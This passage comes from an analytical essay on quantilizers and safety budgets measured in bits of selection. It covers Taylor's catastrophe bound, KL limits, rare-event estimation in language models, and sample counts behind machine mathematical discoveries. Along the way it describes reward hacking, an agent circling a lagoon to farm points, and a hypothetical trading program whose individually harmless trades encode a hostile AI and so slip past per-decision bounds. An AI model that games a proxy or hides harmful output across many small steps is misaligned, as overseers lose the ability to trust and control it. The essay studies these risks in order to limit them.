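This result relies on good states being common. Everitt and colleagues assume, for instance, that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least one half. The best threshold in the example then keeps at least 3.2% of all states, about 32 times the number of corrupt states. Keeping that many takes at most 5 bits of selection. If only one state in a million had a high true reward, the same 0.1% of corrupt states would outnumber the good ones a thousand to one, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

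Everitt and colleagues also show that what the agent chooses among matters. Many policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state, so picking one of them at random gives no protection. Similarly, r must include every version of a catastrophic plan, however it is worded.

### Whether a cleverer method can do better

Any method that succeeds with probability s must give some solution a density ratio of at least s/p. A plan can solve the task and still be catastrophic, for example a cancer treatment that starts an epidemic. Operators who know only r must therefore allow for the possibility that all the catastrophes are among the solutions the method favours most. When r is no larger than p and individual outputs have small probabilities, every method has a worst-case risk of at least r × s/p. A quantilizer with q = p/s has exactly this worst-case risk.

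To do better, the operators need to know something about where the catastrophes are. For example, if they knew that no solution was catastrophic, the coin-tossing system could cause a catastrophe only when it returned an ordinary draw. The risk would then be r/2, even for p = 10^-12, where Taylor's bound is empty. Evidence that solutions are safe could therefore help far more than a better choice of q.

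### What an empty bound means

A catastrophe can be unlikely even when the bound is empty. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, catastrophes are as common in the top trillionth of the distribution as anywhere else, so the risk stays at about r, one in a billion in this example, however hard the system selects. If the proxy penalizes harm, the risk is even lower.

The risk reaches r/q only if every catastrophic output ranks in the top fraction q. More generally, if a fraction a of the catastrophes, weighted by probability, rank that high, the risk is:

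probability of catastrophe = a × r/q

For p = 10^-12 and s = 0.5, the risk is 500 × a, where a is the fraction of catastrophes that score in the top 2 × 10^-12 of outputs. The risk stays below 1% if a is less than one in 50,000. If harm and score were unrelated, a would be only about one in 500 billion. The proxy would have to favour harmful outputs strongly enough to raise a about 10 million times before the risk reached 1%.

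Everitt and colleagues give a reason not to assume that harm and score are unrelated. They note that randomizing would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random, but in their examples the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, because corruption makes them score well. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high score while it lost every race. A plan for a breakthrough might similarly score well because it takes control of more money or equipment than anyone intended. Selection would make this kind of harm more common, but it would not do the same for accidents unrelated to score.

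### Nine bits of KL divergence

The 23.3-bit budget limits the largest density ratio. Limiting KL divergence instead gives much weaker protection. The lower bound on KL divergence derived earlier for solutions also applies to catastrophes, with r in place of p. When r = 10^-9, a method limited to 9 bits of KL divergence can return catastrophes about 33% of the time, while a quantilizer with 9 selection bits returns them at most 512 times in a billion.

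The coin-tossing system that finds a one-in-a-million solution half the time also has a KL divergence of nine bits. So a KL limit loose enough to allow this breakthrough would also allow a catastrophe one time in three.

To hold the risk to 1% with a limit on KL divergence alone, the operators would have to set it at about 0.22 bits. At that limit, no method could find a one-in-a-million solution more than about 1.7% of the time. For the same 1% risk, a quantilizer's limit would be 23.3 bits, and it could find the solution every time. Because KL divergence depends only logarithmically on how rare an event is, a KL limit barely distinguishes a base probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

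Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can still give a useful guarantee if its rewards are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength β, the ideal result makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before training. The guarantee comes from this cap on the density ratio. Real training may not reach the ideal result, and a measured KL divergence alone doesn't show that the cap holds.

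### Spending the budget over many decisions

The analysis so far assumes that the system makes only one selection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because bits of selection from separate decisions add up whenever harm depends on the combination of actions. If two decisions each use q = 1/8, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing once from the top eighth of all pairs would make no pair more than 8 times as likely.

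A research system that filters seven successive steps at q = 0.1 therefore uses all 23.3 bits. If it filtered complete projects once at q = 0.1, it would use 3.3 bits.

When each decision is either catastrophic or harmless by itself, the risks add, so a thousand decisions are at most a thousand times as risky as one. This reduces the budget for each decision by 10 bits, from 23.3 to 13.3.

Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution gives each option equal probability. Neither option can become more than twice as likely, so each decision involves at most one bit of selection and looks harmless. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the resulting file after a million minutes, the trades could encode any million-bit program, including a hostile AI. An ordinary quantilizer would have no particular reason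 to do this, but a bound that considers each decision separately doesn't rule it out.

### When the proxy also misses benefits

Taylor's proof requires costs that are never negative, which means that the proxy may overlook harm but not benefit. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. He divides an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the system can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Human demonstrations are k-adequate if their implicit reward averages at least −k. If the implicit reward can never exceed c, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least:

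expected explicit reward − (k + (1 − q) × c)/q

With c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee, and the subtracted term is 100 when q = 0.01 and k = 1. Allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 raises the term to 199, because the demonstrations may now contain larger hidden harms, offset by hidden benefits. A quantilizer might reproduce the harms without the benefits.

If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but harms have a known maximum, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. The catastrophe bound r/q avoids this problem because it counts only bad outcomes, not any good that might compensate for them.

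Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that differs from the true objective:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

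He trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction of demonstrations, ranked by proxy score, using fractions from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the proxy.

The reinforcement learner exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed it on the true objective. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

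The theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the proxy can only overestimate. Quantilization did best in Hopper, which has no such guarantee. This may be partly because Hopper had more demonstrations. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. Carey also cautions that the trained systems only approximate the quantilizers in the theory. The experiments suggest that a few bits of selection can avoid the worst exploitation of a proxy, but they don't test the rare catastrophes that the budget is meant to guard against.

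### How much selection researchers have proposed

The usual examples in the literature involve little selection. MIRI's q = 0.1 and q = 0.01 come to 3.3 and 6.6 bits, and Carey's fractions range from 1 to 6.6 bits. Selecting 6.6 bits would raise the chance of finding a one-in-a-million breakthrough to one in ten thousand. With R = 1%, the same amount of selection satisfies the bound if r is at most one in ten thousand, a much weaker requirement than the one in a billion assumed above.

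Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilizers and satisficers (systems that take the first action that exceeds some threshold) are unlikely to be cost-effective safety measures, because weaker optimization restricts planning and execution in general and so reduces performance significantly. The paper also says researchers have not tested most methods of limiting optimization in frontier systems. The exception it gives is short-sighted training, in which an overseer approves individual steps and the system gets no reward for later consequences.

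The paper gives no figure for the performance loss, which must depend on the task and the budget. If one draw in ten solves a routine programming problem, 3.3 bits are enough to solve it every time under a perfect proxy, so the only drawback of a 23-bit budget would be the extra draws. If only one draw in a trillion solves the problem, the chance of success with the same budget would be at most one in 100,000. DeepMind's judgement therefore seems most convincing for tasks that people almost never solve, or for quantiles as wide as those in the usual examples.

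A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that proposes a numerical safety margin in bits. Recent research instead tries to find the point beyond which more selection makes results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and develops methods for tuning selection to it. The threshold is the peak of the true reward when that reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. The true reward may instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

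The appropriate selection strength can also vary a good deal between systems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots using images and written instructions. Its experiments with softer selection use 75 candidates, which allows at most 6.2 bits. Soft selection spreads the probability over several high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top scorer. With some soft settings, the model completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the 43.8% it achieved without steering. Very soft selection lost most of that gain.

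*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the proxy rather than the strength of selection. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses the reward model is uncertain about, so that unfamiliar responses are less likely to be selected. This might reduce the fraction of catastrophes that rank near the top, but it doesn't change Taylor's bound, which holds for any proxy.

None of these methods gives a margin against rare catastrophes. A moderate number of test outputs can show where average quality peaks, but an event with a probability of one in a billion would hardly affect the average. A margin requires an estimate of r. If n independent draws from the base distribution include no catastrophe, r is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million harmless draws therefore support a budget of about 11.7 bits at R = 1%, provided that the testers would recognize a catastrophic output and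 that the base distribution is the same in deployment.

A quantilizer that finds a one-in-a-million solution half the time needs r to be at most 2 × 10^-8. Showing this by testing alone would take about 150 million harmless draws, 150 times as many as it takes on average to find one solution. The ratio is the same for rarer breakthroughs, so anyone who can make only enough draws for the search can't verify its safety this way. They would need some other reason to believe that people's proposals are catastrophic far less often than they are breakthroughs.

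## How improbable is a breakthrough under a human-like prior?

The most obvious way to estimate p is to count how much work people did before they made a discovery. For illustration, suppose 10,000 researchers worked in a field for ten years and made one major discovery. That is one success in 100,000 researcher-years. If each draw is one researcher-year, p is about 10^-5, and finding the discovery takes log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits.

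A single success allows only a rough estimate of p. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, observing one gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 for the expected number. So p could be between 2.5 × 10^-7 and 5.6 × 10^-5, or 14.1 to 21.9 bits.

It is also unclear whose work to count. If only 100 of the 10,000 researchers were trying to solve this problem, the discovery took 1,000 researcher-years, or 10 bits. This figure is arguably better, because a human-like prior consists of what people produce when given the task. But the other 9,900 may have produced methods and results that the 100 used.

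### What counts as one draw

The choice of a researcher's year as one draw was arbitrary. If one draw is a researcher's working day, at 250 days a year, the same history contains 25 million draws and one discovery, which gives 24.6 bits. If one draw is the whole field's work for a decade, there is one draw and one success, which gives 0 bits.

These figures can all be consistent. A selector that picks the best of 100,000 researcher-years examines as much work as one that picks the best of 25 million researcher-days. The daily figure is 8 bits higher because each draw contains 1/250 as much work.

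However, this assumes that a single day's work can contain the discovery. Someone might notice a strange patch of mould in a day, but a discovery that depends on a five-year drug trial can't fit into a day or even a researcher-year. If every draw starts from scratch, p for that discovery is zero with either unit, and no amount of selection helps. Dividing the number of discoveries by the number of days still gives a small positive number, but it isn't any system's probability of making the discovery in one draw.

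The unit must therefore be whatever the system produces in one draw, such as a ten-page proposal or a simulated year of laboratory work, together with the materials it starts from. The catastrophe probability r must use the same unit. If breakthroughs and catastrophes can both happen on any day, switching from days to years multiplies p and r by about the same factor, so the ratio p/r, which determines whether a quantilizer can meet its risk limit, stays about the same. But if a catastrophe can happen within a day and a breakthrough takes a year, then p is zero for one-day draws while r is not.

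A system could also assemble a year's work from 250 daily draws, each continuing from the one before. Suppose each day's planned action is one that a researcher would take 90% of the time. The probability that a researcher follows the whole plan is 0.9^250, or about 4 × 10^-12, which corresponds to 38 bits. A filter that allows only likely actions would allow every action in this plan, even though hardly anyone would carry out the whole plan.

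A long project can take far fewer than 38 bits, because p includes every sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and most research can succeed despite some mistakes. If the project still succeeds with up to 25 bad days, more than half of researchers would complete it, so it takes less than one bit.

### Multiplying insights

Another way to estimate p is to list the insights a breakthrough would need and multiply their probabilities. If the breakthrough needs ten independent insights and a draw has a 1 in 100 chance of containing each, then p is 10^-20. Each insight contributes 6.64 bits, for a total of 66.4.

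Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, makes a similar argument about hiring. Requiring one more above-median skill takes about one bit of selection, so it roughly doubles the number of people an employer must test. Testing all ten billion people on Earth provides only about 33 bits (Wentworth rounds this up to 34). Training scales much better, because the time needed to teach ten skills is roughly the sum of the times for each. But most institutions don't know how to train people well.

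The argument depends on how strongly the skills are related. Wentworth acknowledges that people who are good at mathematics tend to write better too, so selecting for both skills takes somewhat less than two bits. He thinks such correlations are too weak to matter much, and that the amount of search needed would stop growing exponentially only if the correlation rose rapidly as the list of skills grew.

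Insights seem more likely than job skills to meet that condition, since one often leads to the next. The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

p = P(first insight) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Shared background knowledge can have an even larger effect. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 has an unusual combination of training that gives them a 50% chance of having each insight. For everyone else the chance is slightly under 1%, so that each insight still has an overall probability of 1%. Almost all draws with all ten insights then come from the well-prepared researchers, and:

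p ≈ 1/1,000 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 10^-6

Background knowledge has reduced the total from 66.4 bits to about 20, without making any single insight more common. The table compares several assumptions.

| Ten insights, each with an overall probability of 1% | p | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10^-20 | 66.4 |
| Each later insight has a 10% chance, given the earlier ones | 10^-11 | 36.5 |
| One researcher in 1,000 has a 50% chance of each | 10^-6 | 20 |
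| Anyone who has one insight has all ten | 10^-2 | 6.6 |

Small errors also compound. If the ten insights are independent but each has a probability of 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 100, the total falls by ten bits. Hardly anyone could estimate the probability of an unknown insight to within a factor of two. An estimate may also overlook other routes to the same result. If 1,000 different sets of insights would each solve the problem, p could be up to 1,000 times higher, which would remove up to ten more bits.

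Decomposition is therefore more useful for finding out what an estimate depends on than for producing one. An estimate that some technology needs 66 bits, for example, depends mostly on the assumption that its parts are independent.

### Extrapolating from a model's samples

A language model has a clear unit of sampling, one output for a given prompt, and one can take as many draws as the budget allows. But a small sample almost never contains a very rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that one can't tell from a sample with no successes whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

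One solution is importance sampling. Instead of drawing from the base distribution P, one draws from an altered distribution A that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the alteration:

p = average over draws from A of (P(x)/A(x) if x is in the target set, 0 otherwise)

For example, if one in ten altered draws is a success, and the alteration made each success 1,000 times more likely, then p is 0.1/1,000, or 10^-4. The correction factor here is 1/1,000, the reciprocal of the density ratio.

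Wu and Hilton tested two versions of importance sampling on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often, on random inputs, a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-5, by running each model on about 4.3 billion samples of each type of input. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

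They also tested methods that work without finding an example of the rare output. One of these splits the model's internal activations into two components and recombines components from different samples. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes the components are independent. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. Fitting a bell curve and reading off its tail was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

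These results make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. In the same range, they found that the best method depends on how one penalizes errors. Their method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

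When operators use a quantilizer, underestimating r is dangerous because the true risk may exceed the calculated bound. If they underestimate p, they select harder than necessary and use up more of their safety budget. If they overestimate p, they select too little and probably miss the breakthrough.

A breakthrough takes far more than a single token, but other researchers have extended the work to complete texts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting needed. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the endings of short stories, favouring versions that were unusually hard to read. This let them estimate frequencies orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling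 could reach with similar computation, although they say only that the most extreme estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

A related family of methods divides a rare event into stages. If there are five stages and one in ten of the draws that reach each stage passes it, the overall probability is 10^-5, but no single pass rate is hard to measure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach, with as few as 200 evaluations, to study excessively long outputs from ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They caution that each probability applies only to the artificial distribution of prompts they chose, not to how people use the models.

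*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs by pausing partway through each batch of texts and devoting more of the remaining samples to promising beginnings. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5. With 14,336 samples per run, the average estimates from the best versions of the method over 40 runs were within 1% to 4% of this value.

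That agreement is partly luck. The reference value came from about a million direct samples, which would contain only 13 toxic stories, so its statistical error is roughly 28%. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the probability itself. The best version did about as well as direct sampling with twice as many samples, a gain of one bit.

### Forecasting from the ten best prompts

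*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of rarity. It estimates how likely a model is to produce a harmful output for the most effective of many prompts, given measurements on far fewer. Each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, h, is converted into the score −ln(−ln h). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

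Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error across the main experiments was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

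In principle, an experimenter could apply this to research by describing 1,000 different scientists to a model, measuring how often each simulated scientist solves a problem, and forecasting the success rate of the best in a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, or about ten bits. Most of their measurements also use the probability of one specific text, which they chose because it takes little compute to calculate. That probability excludes every other wording, so it is closer to the probability of one exact proof than to p.

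### Why breakthroughs are harder to extrapolate

All these methods need either some successes or a measure of partial progress. Importance sampling needs a distribution that often produces the rare output. Researchers can make one for harmful text by altering the model, but anyone who had one for an unsolved problem would already have solved it. Jones and colleagues' method needs prompts with measurable probabilities, and if a thousand simulated scientists all fail, there is no trend to extrapolate.

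Methods that work in stages need a way to identify promising partial attempts. When Liu and colleagues grouped unfinished stories at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story. When they grouped the stories only by their toxicity so far, the method was less efficient than direct sampling, because early toxicity predicted the ending poorly. Dorman and colleagues likewise warn that when most outputs entirely lack the property of interest, one has to construct a smoother measure that correlates with it. This may be possible for problems like designing a stronger alloy, where a small improvement is measurable, but it is much harder for a theorem whose proof depends on one missing idea.

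Treating a model's rare outputs as people's rare outputs is also a problem. Dorman and colleagues found hard-to-read stories, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. They note that no human would write this, although the model gave it a high probability. If an imitator behaves in some inhuman way once in a million draws, that behavior is 1,000 times as common as anything people do once in a billion. An estimate of 10^-9 might be accurate for the imitator but wrong for the people it imitates. Operators running the system care about the imitator's p, but they can't assume that its rare successes are as safe as human work.

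### Discoveries made and not made

Historical counts also tend to overestimate p, because people usually count only the effort behind successful discoveries. Imagine 1,000 open problems that each receive 100,000 researcher-years of work, with a true p of 10^-7 per researcher-year. Each problem has about a 1% chance of being solved, so researchers solve about ten of them. A historian who studies one solved problem sees one success in 100,000 researcher-years and concludes that p is 10^-5. This estimate is 100 times too high, so it understates the selection needed by 6.6 bits. Counting all 1,000 problems gives ten successes in 100 million researcher-years, which recovers the true p of 10^-7.

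The discoveries in the record were also, almost by definition, within reach of the effort people made. If ten billion people each made one attempt at a problem, they would probably not find a solution with p far below 10^-10. So a history of successes can't show how improbable the hardest breakthroughs are.

If nobody has solved a problem, failed attempts give only an upper limit on p. After N independent failures, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, by the same rule that limits r after a run of harmless draws.

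If 10,000 researchers work on a problem for thirty years without success, N is 300,000 and p is below 10^-5, so finding the solution takes at least 16.6 bits. The true figure could be 20 bits or 200, whereas the 16.6 bits in the opening example was an estimate from one success.

How far an estimate goes beyond that minimum depends on one's starting beliefs. Suppose someone considers every order of magnitude from 1 down to 10^-30 equally plausible. The 300,000 failures roughly rule out the first five orders of magnitude, and the middle of the remaining range is 10^-17.5, or 58 bits. If the original range had extended to 10^-60, the middle would be 10^-32.5, or 108 bits, with the extra 50 bits coming entirely from the choice of range.

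### When knowledge changes the prior

p also changes when people learn something new. If a breakthrough needs ten independent insights at 1 in 100 each, and four of them appear in textbooks, only six remain. The selection needed falls from 66.4 bits to 39.9 without any selection by the machine.

This is how a field can make discoveries that no individual could plausibly make alone. Finding all ten insights in one draw takes about 10^20 attempts. If people can recognize and publish each insight when it appears, finding them one after another takes about 100 attempts each, or 1,000 in total. The attempts add instead of multiplying, as they do for training in Wentworth's argument. But if an insight looks worthless until the other nine are in place, nobody will publish it and the attempts will multiply. Wentworth's argument has a similar condition, since he suggests that systematic training requires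 some test of whether it is working.

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus about a decade apart. This timing is easier to explain if seventeenth-century mathematics had raised p for anyone who studied it than if p had been the same for the previous two thousand years. For the same reason, failures before an important result are weak evidence about p after it.

Tools have a similar effect. If a computer lets a chemist test 1,000 candidate molecules in the time one used to take, p per researcher-year might rise by a factor of up to 1,000, which would remove up to ten bits. Some of the selection then happens in the chemist's ordinary work, so it no longer counts towards the quantilizer's bits.

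But the human-like prior now describes people with the new tool, so r may have changed too. Cheaper DNA synthesis, for example, could make both new vaccines and new pathogens more likely. The guarantee depends on p/r, so new knowledge makes it easier to meet only when it raises p by a larger factor than r.

A trained model's prior also depends on when people wrote its training text. Operators can supply newer results in the prompt. They can also ask the model to imitate researchers from a later date, but this gives it no new information.

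### Which figures are measurements

For technologies that don't exist yet, such as molecular manufacturing or a treatment that stops ageing, history gives only an upper limit on p. Even that limit depends on assumptions about how many people have seriously tried, what counts as an attempt, and whether the attempts were independent. The number of missing insights, the probability of each and the correlation between them are all guesses. Figures such as 20 or 66 bits are therefore assumptions, and the difference between them can determine whether a breakthrough fits within a given safety budget.

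The studies of rare outputs measured the probability of single tokens, harmful answers, toxic or unreadable stories, and overly long outputs. None estimated how often a model would solve an open scientific problem. Sample counts from AI systems that have made discoveries are more direct evidence, but only for problems those systems solved.

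## How much selection did recorded machine discoveries take?

A count of attempts gives p directly if the attempts are independent draws from one distribution and someone has recorded the failures as well as the successes. Few machine discoveries meet both conditions. Many systems improve their candidates in rounds instead of starting afresh each time. Most current models have also been trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, so they may need far fewer attempts than the 1/p expected for a person.

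### Move 37

The best-known figure concerns a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, in March 2016. It was the 37th move of their second game. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said that, by AlphaGo's calculations, the chance of a human choosing that move was one in ten thousand. With expert human play as the base distribution and that one move as the target set, the selection is log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits.

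AlphaGo could make such a calculation because Google DeepMind first trained it on thousands of expert games to learn how people play. It then trained against different versions of itself, which improved it and changed its style of play. One neural network proposed moves, a second was trained to predict the winner and served as the evaluator, and a search procedure combined the two.

A program choosing at random would need far fewer than 10,000 draws to find move 37. With 36 stones on a board of 361 points, there were about 325 places to play, so it would pick the move about once in 325 tries, which is 8.3 bits of selection. Expert habits had made the move about 30 times less likely than it would be by chance. A human-like prior usually helps a search, but it can hinder one where people have learned to avoid the right answer.

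The 13.3 bits also measure the selection AlphaGo applied, which may be much more than it needed. A professional as strong as Lee would have won about half the time, so if the target set is every way of winning the game, p is about 0.5 and one bit of selection is enough. The 13.3 bits are still the relevant figure for a bound on harm, because the bound depends on the density ratio of whatever the system actually returns.

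### More samples from the same model

Repeated sampling from a language model is closer to the blind draws that the arithmetic assumes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, often by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-sample result from any system at the time was 43%.

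If every issue had p = 0.159, twenty samples would have solved 97% of them, so p must vary widely between issues. Since n samples mostly solve the issues with p above 1/n, a coverage curve shows roughly how many issues need each number of bits of selection. Going from 1 sample to 250 takes about eight doublings, or eight bits, and it raised coverage by 40 percentage points, so each extra bit solved about another 5% of the issues. The remaining 44% might need 9 bits or 90, because 250 failures on an issue show only that its p is probably below 1.2%.

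Coverage counts an issue as solved if any sample is correct, so the correct sample still has to be identified. Brown and colleagues note that a computer can do this in coding and formal proofs by verifying the answers.

First Proof (2026), a test of research mathematics, set ten problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved seven for $36 when tested directly. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses more compute with Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. That is 52 times the cost, or 5.7 doublings, for two more problems. The last few solutions were again expensive, though ten problems are too few to fit a curve and a harness does more than choose among samples.

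### Searching in rounds

In two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model rewrites computer programs, an evaluator runs and scores each program, and the better ones go into the prompts for later rounds. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions along each axis, in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

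The evaluator in these searches verifies the final result, since a computer can check every triple of points in a cap set. It also gives partial credit, because a program that builds a somewhat larger cap set is a better starting point even if it breaks no record.

When a search rewards partial progress, the sample count alone isn't enough to calculate the bits of selection. In an invented example, a run draws a million programs. If each program is an independent draw from the original model, the run applies at most 19.9 bits. If the run instead consists of 20 rounds of 50,000 programs, and each round keeps an improvement that had a 1 in 50,000 chance given the one before, the bits add to 20 × 15.6, or 312. If only one run in thirty reaches the record and the developers keep that one, choosing among runs adds another 4.9 bits.

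AlphaProof Nexus, a later system, lets us compare searching with and without evolution. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

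In the full system, agents shared a population of proof sketches, which other models ranked for plausibility and novelty. The researchers later tried the simplest version, in which independent agents only write proof steps and read Lean's error messages. It also proved all nine Erdős results, but cost more on the hardest ones. On those problems, the success rate was low with few agents and rose with more.

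This suggests that elaborate evolution mainly saved compute. But we can't count the attempts as blind draws, because even the simplest agent uses each error message to correct its next attempt.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Reports of discoveries usually leave out the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark includes both successes and failures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult among those still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to submit a Lean proof or disproof.

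GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied settings. Counting everything, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
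| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each. All 172 of those attempts failed.

Astra's two successes in 68 conjectures give a rate of about 3%, or 5.1 bits, but that rate doesn't describe any single problem in the set. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would happen less than once in a billion times if its chance on each conjecture were 3%. Six successes in six attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that its chance of disproving problem 74 is at least 61% per attempt, so finding a solution takes less than one bit of selection from Astra's own outputs.

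It's harder to estimate how many bits problems 548 and 571 need, because Astra solved each only once in three attempts. A one-in-three success rate implies 1.6 bits each. But suppose Astra's chance of success per attempt was about 1% on these two problems and on all 56 that it failed to solve. Astra made 178 attempts at these 58 problems, so we'd expect about two successes, and each would look like a one-in-three success rate. In that case, the two problems need about 6.5 bits each. We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. We also can't infer much about any single unsolved problem, since a solver with a 60% chance of success per attempt would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

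Costs also reflect the unequal difficulty of the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Once a model has solved the easy problems, further spending goes mostly to hard ones.

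The target set here is narrower than the set of correct proofs, because a model may find an argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem. An OpenAI model's written solution was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a known result that the Lean library lacked. Astra's chance of finding a proof could therefore be well above its measured success rate.

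The target set correctly includes every valid argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 seemed essentially the same to them.

### Hundreds of results in October 2026

The solved share of this set rose quickly, reaching 17 of 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions from anyone, not just one model, but many of them came from a single release by OpenAI on 6 October.

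That release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and did not disclose which ones it failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that one model produced the results, mostly from a single prompt, which told it to resolve each problem even if the problem was listed as open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

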